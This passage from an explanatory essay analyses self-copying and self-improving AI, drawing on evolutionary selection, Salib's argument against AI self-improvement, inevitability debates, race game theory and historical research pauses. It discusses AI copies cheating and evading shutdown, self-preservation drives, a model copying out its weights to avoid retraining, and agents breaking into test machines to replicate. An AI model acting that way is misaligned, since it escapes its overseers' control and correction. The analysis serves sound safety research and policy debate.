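Copies would almost certainly spread at different rates, since some would earn more or cost less to run than others, but this wouldn't necessarily make them better at their tasks. At the rents that Air and colleagues give, a model with 27 billion weights on one older chip costs a fifth to a quarter as much to run as a mid-sized model on two H100s, so the same income would support four or five times as many copies of the smaller model. Selection could favour small replicators, as it did in Tierra and the evoloop, and replace capable agents with a larger number of cheap, mediocre ones.

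Hendrycks expects several AI generations to pass within minutes. In the Palisade Research tests, however, each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and a copy that rents its computer must also save up for another. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a change that lets it leave 10% more offspring. Its descendants would need about 72 generations to make up half the population. That would take ten weeks at one generation a day, but six years at one a month, and by then developers would have released many better models.

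### What would selection favour?

Hendrycks is more concerned with how evolved AI would behave than with how capable it would be. He expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and more companies will copy it. He argues that even if some developers build agents that put people first, less scrupulous competitors will displace them.

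Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from breeding, and this process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. AI companies similarly decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Such control means selection need not produce selfishness, though it doesn't guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. Hendrycks anticipates this objection, arguing that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices differ little from natural selection. People may also come to depend on some systems too heavily to withdraw them.

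This objection is much weaker for copies that nobody controls. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without supervision and competing for resources, could pose a grave danger. But they think intelligent systems might then plan their own evolution, in which case deliberate redesign would matter more than blind selection.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two biologists and an AI researcher) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI that can evolve may soon emerge from current trends. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes their evolutionary approach but thinks the danger is further off. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds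 that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

There is no agreed way to measure how close such evolution is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible test for when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need special controls. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticised Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments instead of the formal models available in biology and economics.

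In a very simple model, whether selection favours honesty depends on how much cheating helps a copy reproduce and how often cheats are shut down. Suppose cheating customers lets a copy leave 10% more offspring, but the owners of the machines shut down 15% of the cheats before those cheats reproduce. Cheats then leave about 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.94 times as many offspring as honest copies, so selection favours honesty. If the owners shut down only 5%, the figure is about 1.05 and selection favours cheating.

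### What would a better model cost?

A copy that redesigns itself doesn't have to wait for a variant that happens to be better, but it has to pay for the redesign work as well as the hardware it runs on. Renting two H100s to run a mid-sized model costs $44,000 to $70,000 a year.

Training a new model of that size from scratch costs far more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights, the text has 15 trillion tokens, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training then takes about 4.4 million chip hours and costs $11 million to $17.5 million at the same rents. That money would keep 250 copies running for a year. This calculation assumes that the first attempt works. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of released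 models. At that ratio, the whole project would cost as much as running 2,500 copies for a year, and the new model might be no better than the one the copies already use.

A large population of copies could share the cost of the training run, which would come to only $110 to $175 each among 100,000 copies. But those copies would need $4.4 billion to $7 billion a year for rent, and no published test has required copies to earn enough to pay their own rent. Training a large model also works best on thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, which copies on scattered machines wouldn't have.

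Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, is much cheaper. At H100 prices, the whole budget of an agent in RSI Arena comes to $2,800 to $4,300, excluding the cost of the base model. That is less than a month's rent for a mid-sized copy. A copy could use fine-tuning to get better at its particular work if it can tell which of its past attempts succeeded.

Rewriting the scaffold requires no training, yet it roughly tripled one model's benchmark score in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. A copy working alone could make similar changes, but it would have to find its own tests, and nobody would notice if it wrongly concluded that it had improved. It could also measure success by its income, which it couldn't raise by writing a fake log, but income is a slow and noisy measure. Sharing notes between copies takes almost no resources, but the gains are uncertain because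 models are still poor at writing notes that other agents can use.

The cheapest way for a self-copying system to improve substantially would be to switch to a better model that someone else has trained. When a developer releases better open weights, a copy can download them and keep its own notes and scaffold. It then benefits from an expensive training run while paying only for the download and perhaps a larger machine. A population of copies outside any project could therefore keep improving for years, but mostly only as fast as people publish new models.

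### Reasons to improve and reasons not to

Whether an AI would try to improve itself depends partly on its goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to improve itself, acquire resources, protect itself and keep its goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system whose goal is to win chess games, for example, will win more if it plays better, has more computers and stays switched on. A system can have these reasons without having evolved. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and Boudry and Friederich quote him as expecting a strong drive to self-preservation in AIs "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

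Two of these drives can conflict. Improving a system may change its goals, and the improved system will then no longer pursue the old ones. The legal scholar Peter Salib built an argument on this conflict. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, explains that he uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act. His argument has six steps:

1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
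2. Whatever its goal, it has reason to gather resources and to disable anything that might stop it. A more capable system with different goals is therefore a threat to its maker.
3. Neither people nor AIs know how to make sure that a more capable system has the goals they want.
4. An AI that could improve itself would therefore have reason to wait until it had solved this problem, known as alignment.
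5. AIs will probably be able to recognise the danger before they are able to improve themselves.
6. They may also be able to cooperate well enough to avoid a race in which each improves itself because the others might.

The third step may hold even if an AI gives its successor the same scoring rule that shaped its own training. Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips. If the rule rewards each system only for its own paper clips, the two compete for metal. Even with a shared score, the successor may learn a different goal, because training rewards any behaviour that goes with a high score. If one AI earned its score by bending wire and the other by casting metal, each may come to value its own method.

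Salib cites an experiment in which an AI received rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. A model's learned goals are spread across its weights, and nobody can yet read them reliably, so an AI can't just copy them into a successor that it trains. A system that required proof that its successor was trustworthy would face a related problem, the Löbian obstacle. An AI also couldn't count on undoing a mistake because, as Salib points out in a shorter version of the paper, a successor with changed goals would have no reason to change them back.

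For the fifth step, Salib considers all six orders in which AIs could acquire three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI and solving alignment. He expects them to come in that order, because almost anyone can understand the danger, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. So he predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were the easiest of the three, AIs would improve themselves without pausing, but people would probably have solved it too.

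Salib first wrote the paper in May 2023, and experience since then counts against its stronger claims. He noted that GPT-4 could already explain the danger. Later models can presumably explain it too, yet they write most of Anthropic's code and help to train their successors. This shows that a system can describe a risk without acting to avoid it. It doesn't refute his argument, because these models work under human direction and may not have lasting goals of their own.

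The evidence that AI systems have the traits this argument requires is mixed. Uuk and colleagues reviewed systems up to mid-2025 and found weak evidence for self-preservation and for goals that drift from the intended ones. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Without that awareness, a system couldn't recognise a threat to its own goals.

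### When copying is safer than improving

An exact copy has the same goals as its parent, so by Salib's reasoning it should be much safer for an AI system to copy itself than to build a better successor. The 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus fits this, since copying out its weights would have preserved the values that retraining could have changed.

Even exact copies can become rivals if each one's goal refers to itself. For example, two systems will compete for the same metal if each has the goal of bending as much metal as possible itself. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He also warns that a large group of copies may behave in ways that don't match any member's goals, as companies and governments do. He thinks running the same model on faster hardware is less risky, although a system that ran thousands of times faster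 might develop different priorities.

Scaffold changes take the fewest resources, and they may also be among the safest improvements for the system because they don't alter the weights. Fine-tuning is riskier because it can change behaviour in ways nobody asked for, as it did with one assistant in RSI Arena. Downloading a newly released model is the riskiest because it replaces all the weights and whatever goals they contain.

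A cautious copy would therefore turn down the upgrade that would help it most. Less cautious copies would accept it, earn more and spread, which is the kind of competition Hendrycks describes. Salib answers that AIs might agree to hold back, but he admits that such an agreement could break down as the number of AIs grows. It would be most stable among exact copies of a cautious AI, since there would be no bolder variants to outcompete the rest.

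## Does the argument that this research is inevitable hold?

Like Salib's cautious AIs, AI developers who hold back may lose out to those who don't. Some people conclude that research towards self-copying, self-improving machines will go ahead whatever anyone decides. This inevitability argument can mean several things, from a modest claim about the distant future to advice about which job to take.

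### Premises and conclusions

A full version of the argument has five premises:

1. Such a machine is feasible.
2. As long as research continues, people eventually build whatever is feasible and useful.
3. No company or country can stop the research alone, because its rivals would carry on.
4. Existing AI already speeds up the work so much that institutions can't keep pace.
5. Nobody could enforce an agreement among all the rivals to stop.

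The technological completion conjecture is the best-known statement of the idea that useful things get built. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. A line of research may go unfunded for decades, but general progress eventually makes it so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people never get round to developing a technology that they could have developed.

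Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives lead people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose. Their argument is about AI that replaces workers in general, which includes AI researchers.

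People draw at least four conclusions from arguments like these, and each needs different support.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build such a machine some day | 1 and 2 | Research never stops for good |
| It will happen soon | All five | The remaining steps are few or easy |
| Nobody can change when or how it happens | 3, 4 and 5 | Only one design and one order of invention will work |
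| One may as well take part | 3, 4 and 5 | Helping with something harmful is acceptable if it will happen anyway |

Bostrom's conjecture supports only the claim that somebody will eventually build the machine. It gives no dates, and he accepts that funding can bring some capabilities forward and leave others until later. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, and on individual choices. Suppose researchers will eventually learn both how to automate AI research completely and how to check what goals a model has. The world is probably much safer if they learn to check goals five years before they automate the research than if they learn it five years after.

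Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

### What simultaneous invention shows

The main historical evidence for inevitability is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, collects many more cases in his essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, including the incandescent light bulb, which 23 people invented before Thomas Edison. He concludes that once the supporting technology exists, someone will take the next step, and that it hardly matters which person does.

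Kelly limits this claim to the general form of an invention. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries separately discovered a formula for working out when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. If any one team had missed the formula, others would still have found it, but which country used it first mattered enormously. Kelly himself says that such details often matter more to people than the inevitable part.

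The statistics also support inevitability less than they appear to. The psychologist Dean Simonton analysed 1,546 cases and found that the number of people behind each discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average in some period, this distribution implies that about 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Lists of inventions leave out those that nobody made. Somebody may make them later, which fits Bostrom's conjecture but not the idea that each invention appears as soon as it can.

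Barnett and colleagues also argue for inevitability from the similarities between societies that had no contact. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, both societies had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. But Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines and, as far as anyone knows, never built carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern technology, gives more examples of societies that took surprisingly different paths, and argues that the workable options are limited, but less so than people tend to assume.

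AI research has had fewer independent attempts than most of these examples. Dozens of people could try to make a light bulb in a workshop, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of money. The few companies that can afford it also copy one another, so their similar results are weak evidence that there is only one way to build such a model. Kelly doesn't apply his argument to this case. According to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*, he has called the inevitable rise of superhuman AI a myth that rests on misperceptions.

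### Would people want to build it?

No known theorem rules out a machine that can design a better designer than itself, and people working with AI models already produce new models. A self-sufficient industry that makes its own chips is much further away. The premise that such systems can be built is therefore stronger for software than for hardware.

The claim that such a machine is useful is also stronger for some abilities than for others. A company gains a lot from AI that improves its successors and from being able to copy a model whenever it likes, but little from a model that copies itself without permission. However, installing software and managing servers are useful skills, and a model that has them may be able to copy itself. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build models that could replicate on their own, even though they have little reason to let them do so.

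Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people don't build machines that nobody wants, such as one that spreads caviar on roads. She argues that if a superintelligent machine would probably destroy its makers, it is at least as useless to them. They might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to. This reply works only if the people in charge believe the danger is that high.

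Grace also thinks the economic forces behind even valuable technologies are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin was eventually developed, so this is evidence only that useful technologies can be delayed.

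In response to examples of abandoned technologies, Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power had good substitutes and that human cloning would take generations to bring benefits. They restrict their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This restriction is reasonable, but it could make the claim impossible to test, because whenever people give up a technology, someone can say afterwards that its advantages weren't overwhelming enough. Defenders of the claim would have to say in advance how large an advantage must be to count as overwhelming.

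### Technological determinism

Philosophers and historians have long argued over technological determinism, roughly the idea that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner rejects a naive version in which technology develops purely through an internal dynamic. He also criticises the opposite view, that only the surrounding social system matters. Some technologies favour particular ways of organising people, which is a reason to think carefully before adopting them.

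In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three ideas that people call technological determinism. One is that the laws of nature and the current state of technology determine what comes next, regardless of what anyone wants. Another is that technologies have consequences nobody intended. The third is that a society values efficiency and profit so highly that it stops considering anything else. Bimber thought only the first should be called determinism, because the others leave room for human choices and values.

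By that standard, Barnett and colleagues' argument is mixed. The physical constraints they describe are laws of nature, so you can't build a telescope before somebody can grind lenses. But the economic incentives they describe depend on what customers want, what the law allows and who pays for the damage. *Critical Constructivism* describes a school of research that goes further and denies that technology follows a unique track, because people can usually choose between several workable designs. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electricity industry influenced consumers' choices.

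Still, households would have got refrigerators either way. Such examples show that people can change how a technology works much more often than whether it exists. A determinist can also point out that competition narrows the choices, since a country with weak technology may have to obey one with better technology. Milner and Solstad find support for this in *Technological Change and the International System*, arguing that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion. But in their account, competition between states varies over time, and so does the pressure to keep up.

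### Fast research on purchased chips

METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before supports the premise that AI speeds up the research, but it doesn't show that the research is beyond human control. The work runs on chips that a company buys or rents, in data centres with electricity contracts, and people approve the spending. The company can stop a training run however fast it is progressing. Managers may be unwilling to stop it because rivals would catch up or investors would object, but that makes competition the obstacle rather than speed. The company could lose its ability to stop the work if self-copying agents could survive on machines they had taken over, which no published test has shown.

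Faster research does leave less time to react. Suppose a warning sign appears when, at the old pace, a dangerous machine is four years away. At twice the pace, it is two years away. A law that takes 18 months to pass and six months to come into force would be just in time, but at any faster pace it would be too late. Governments could save the 18 months by passing the law beforehand, with the warning sign as its trigger. Faster research also makes each month of delay more valuable, because at twice the pace a six-month pause holds back as much progress as a one-year pause at the old pace.

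Technical progress also makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Many more groups could then afford it, and inspectors would find it harder to spot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, expects that five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one. He concludes that restraint by the leaders would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

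But restraint would also slow the growth in efficiency, since the leading companies do much of that research. Grace thinks a delay of even a year or two could be valuable, because safety research would continue, governments and their relations with each other would change, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020 as COVID-19 spread. She also thinks a longer delay may be possible, because regulation and public distaste often cause much longer ones.

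### Two versions of the race

Although no rival can stop the research alone, all of them together might be able to. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when they would. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives one rival's payoffs in two possible games, and the other's follow the same pattern.

| Your choice | Rival's choice | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
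|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Race | Races | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, you get 4 by racing instead of 3, and if the rival races, you get 2 instead of 1. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Here a player who races alone gets 3, less than the 4 each gets if both hold back, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a player who holds back alone gets 1 rather than 2. The best choice therefore depends on how likely you think the rival is to hold back. If that probability is q, holding back gives you 1 + 3q on average and racing gives you 2 + q, so holding back is better if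 q is more than a half.

Grace shows how danger can turn one game into the other. In her example, building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also some chance p of a disaster that costs each player 10. If both hold back, each gets 0. Otherwise the average payoffs are

- building alone: 9 − 20p
- holding back while the other builds: −10
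- both building: −1 − 10p each.

If p is between 45% and 90%, as in the 50% case Grace works through, each player should do whatever the other does. Below 45%, building is better regardless of what the other player does, and above 90%, holding back is.

Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and the thresholds are sensitive to them. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, mutual restraint is stable whenever p exceeds about 8%. In 2022 survey results that Grace cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. But even with a loss of 100, building is the better choice if you are sure that your rival will build, unless p exceeds 90%, because in this model a second builder doesn't make disaster more likely. If it did, holding back would be better in more cases.

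### What decides which game is real

The players act on what they believe, so two governments that both privately think the danger is high will still race if each thinks the other is unconcerned. Sharing evidence about the danger could therefore change what they decide to do, even if the technology stays the same.

The players' incentives depend as much on the value of winning as on the danger. If improvement is strongly recursive, with r above 1, a small lead grows, because the better system also improves faster. That makes winning more valuable and pushes the players towards a prisoner's dilemma. But it also leaves less time to find mistakes, which raises the chance of disaster. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, adds that the AI itself might win this race, in which case being first has no value to the people who built it. If r is below 1, leads tend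 to shrink, and coming second is less of a disadvantage.

Companies and countries may also have different incentives. A company's owners keep most of the profit from racing, while everyone shares the risk of a disaster. So companies can face a prisoner's dilemma even when both their governments would prefer mutual restraint. Each government can change its own companies' incentives through taxes, liability or licences, without first reaching an agreement with the other.

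Repetition can also make holding back worthwhile. Suppose the rivals in the prisoner's dilemma above choose again every year, each can see what the other did, and each will race forever once the other has raced. Racing then gains a rival 1 unit this year and loses it 1 in every later year. If there is at least a 50% chance each year that the game continues, holding back is at least as good as racing. But this doesn't work if one victory would end the competition for good, as some people expect of a self-improving machine.

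A side that can't stop a race may still do better by going slowly. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. In one of her examples, the rival spends nothing on safety, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a side that puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. It should still do so, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI. Grace considers the model flawed, and racing is the better choice under other plausible numbers.

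### How dangerous the race is

Even if somebody is certain to finish the race, people can affect how it ends. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race that no team can leave. Each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

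Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when s = µ/(en), so

chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(en),

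or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity is 0.5 instead, it is zero for two teams and 60% for five. So merging teams and building trust both reduce the danger in this model, although neither prevents anyone from building the machine.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make disaster more likely. With two teams and µ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams know everything. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. This is a problem for agreements that rely on inspection, since inspectors might reveal how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

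### Enforcing an agreement

An agreement can deter cheating without perfect enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 1 unit by racing while the other holds back. If inspectors catch cheats with probability d and the penalty is F, cheating leaves a player worse off on average once d × F is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of getting caught, a penalty of just over 2 units is enough. But a country that had secretly built a decisive advantage might be able to ignore the penalty, so it is most important to catch cheats before they get that far.

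Grace argues that people often coordinate without a treaty. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because everyone knows it is a bad idea. People also avoid things that others disapprove of, and countries with similar worries often pass similar laws without negotiating. If most governments came to think that self-improving AI threatened their power, many might restrict it independently. Grace also observes that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so.

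Rivals may still fail to reach an agreement, and one reluctant government with enough chips could wreck it. But the inevitability argument assumes that nobody could enforce an agreement, which is a much stronger claim than that enforcement would be difficult. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Barnett and colleagues assume humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now. He thinks that, over the long term, civilisation is becoming more able to choose its path deliberately.

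### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

In the stag hunt, expectations alone can start a race. Suppose each rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both hold back. If confident predictions of a race lower that estimate to 40%, holding back is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so both race. The predictions then look correct, even though the danger, the technology and the prize have not changed. A bank run works similarly, since depositors who expect others to withdraw their money have good reason to withdraw their own.

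Kelly observes that every inventor he has known, including those who claim not to believe in inevitability, hurries to publish or patent because somebody else might get there first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that when influential people believe in technological determinism, their belief has real consequences. Winner lists the same belief among the causes of what he calls "technological somnambulism", in which people sleepwalk through changes to the conditions of their own lives.

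Beliefs about a rival don't always cause the race, though. In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever a player expects the rival to do, so more optimism would not help. In a stag hunt, optimism helps only if it is justified, because a player who wrongly expects restraint holds back alone and gets the worst payoff. Rivals therefore need good evidence of what the others are doing, rather than encouraging words.

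### Does it follow that one may as well take part?

Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to start it, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs at Mechanize. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have steered technology before, and that talk of inevitability gives those who join in an excuse.

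Going from "it will happen anyway" to "I may as well help" assumes that doing something wrong is acceptable if someone else would do it anyway, which most people reject in ordinary life. If somebody leaves a bicycle unlocked where thieves will certainly take it, that doesn't make it acceptable to steal it first. A new researcher who makes no difference to the pace of the work doesn't bring its benefits any closer either, so the only reasons left to join are the salary and the interest of the work. If the researcher does speed things up, then people can change when self-improving AI arrives.

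Barnett and colleagues accept that people can speed up full automation, and they think people should, because it would bring enormous wealth and medical cures. This reason is separate from their claim that automation is coming anyway, and it makes their advice depend on the outcome being good. Someone who agreed that automation is coming but expected a disaster could just as reasonably try to delay it.

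Other people join AI companies to make the work safer from the inside. That can be a good reason, but only if the people who build a machine can influence how it turns out. Grace doubts that the builders' good intentions would make much difference if they switched on a dangerous machine anyway, though she says she would still give a lot to be there.

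## What happens when people try to hold research back?

Some attempts to hold back useful research have failed as soon as a rival ignored them, but others have worked for months or even decades. Four cases from biology suggest what made the difference.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

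No law backed the request, but laboratories appear to have respected it. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later because none of the feared harms had appeared.

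The pause was fairly easy to observe because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and the letter called for the conference that would decide what came next. The later rules were harder to live with, because by then there was money to be made. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a company the rules did not bind, kept working in California with a gene that chemists had built from scratch, and produced human insulin first.

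### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. It took them 277 reconstructed eggs to get one live lamb. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers to hold off too. Dozens of countries later outlawed human cloning. The United States still has no federal ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against the practice is not binding.

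Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. A company with links to the Raëlian religious movement claimed a birth in 2002 but produced no evidence. The lack of cloned people is partly due to technical difficulty. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two live babies. But researchers in Oregon had already made cloned human embryos in 2013 as a source of stem cells, so somebody willing to accept many miscarriages could probably have tried.

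Few people wanted to clone a child. Infertile couples had other treatments, and a scientist who produced sick children would have lost their career. A cloned child would also be evidence of the offence, since anyone could compare its DNA with the donor's. But one determined person can still defeat a ban. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, which broke his country's rules, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

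### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them spliced genes to make plague and other germs resistant to antibiotics, the kind of experiment Berg's letter had asked scientists to postpone.

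In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban came into force.

The convention has no inspection system, and inspections would have been difficult because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. So the Soviet Union continued its weapons program while the United States held back, and neither could see what the other was doing.

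### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a cell, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves, and one, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her project.

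A mirror bacterium would be the closest thing in biology to an uncontrolled machine that copies and improves itself, because it would reproduce and evolve without anyone's help. But the 38 scientists thought building one was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up a technology that works. Researchers also disagree about which research to hold back. Single mirror proteins could make long-lasting drugs, and some tools for producing them cheaply would also be steps towards a mirror cell.

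### Where AI fits

| Research | Cost of an attempt | What outsiders can see | Who could do it | Expected gain | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Low | Published results | A few dozen laboratories | High, but a short wait cost little | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Human cloning | Moderate | A cloned child | Many clinics and laboratories | Low | No confirmed case |
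| Germ weapons | Moderate for a state | Very little | Dozens of states | High, in some generals' view | Secret Soviet breach |
| Mirror bacteria | High | Grants and papers | A few laboratories | Low | Broad support for holding back, still untested |
| Leading AI models | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Data centres, but not what they compute | A handful of companies | Enormous | Pauses of days or weeks |

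Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but whether a restriction held seems to have depended more on what people expected to gain by breaking it than on how many could do the work. Many clinics could have tried cloning but had little reason to. A single government with a strong reason to cheat undermined the ban on germ weapons. Of the four, germ weapons are closest to AI in what a rival might hope to gain by cheating, but AI, unlike germ weapons, needs large, expensive sites.

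That advantage applies only to improving the leading models. Copying an existing open model takes one or two chips and software that anyone can download, so it is cheap and easy to hide, and many people can do it.

### A red line around copying and improving

Scientists proposed limiting AI systems' ability to copy and improve themselves before the systems could do much of either. The proposal appeared in IDAIS-Beijing, a statement produced in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Its signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, all three have warned that autonomous replication and improvement could threaten humanity's existence within our lifetimes.

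The statement puts copying and improving under the same red line, which is that no AI system should be able to do either to itself without a person's explicit approval and help. The line covers exact copies as well as successors of similar or greater ability.

The wording covers what systems can do, whether or not they do it, so the agents that broke into Palisade Research's test machines and installed working copies of themselves have arguably crossed the line already, though only in a laboratory and on instruction. The wording is more permissive about improvement. A company could automate nearly all its research without crossing the line, as long as a person still approved each new model and did some small part of the work.

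### A dropped pledge, then paused training

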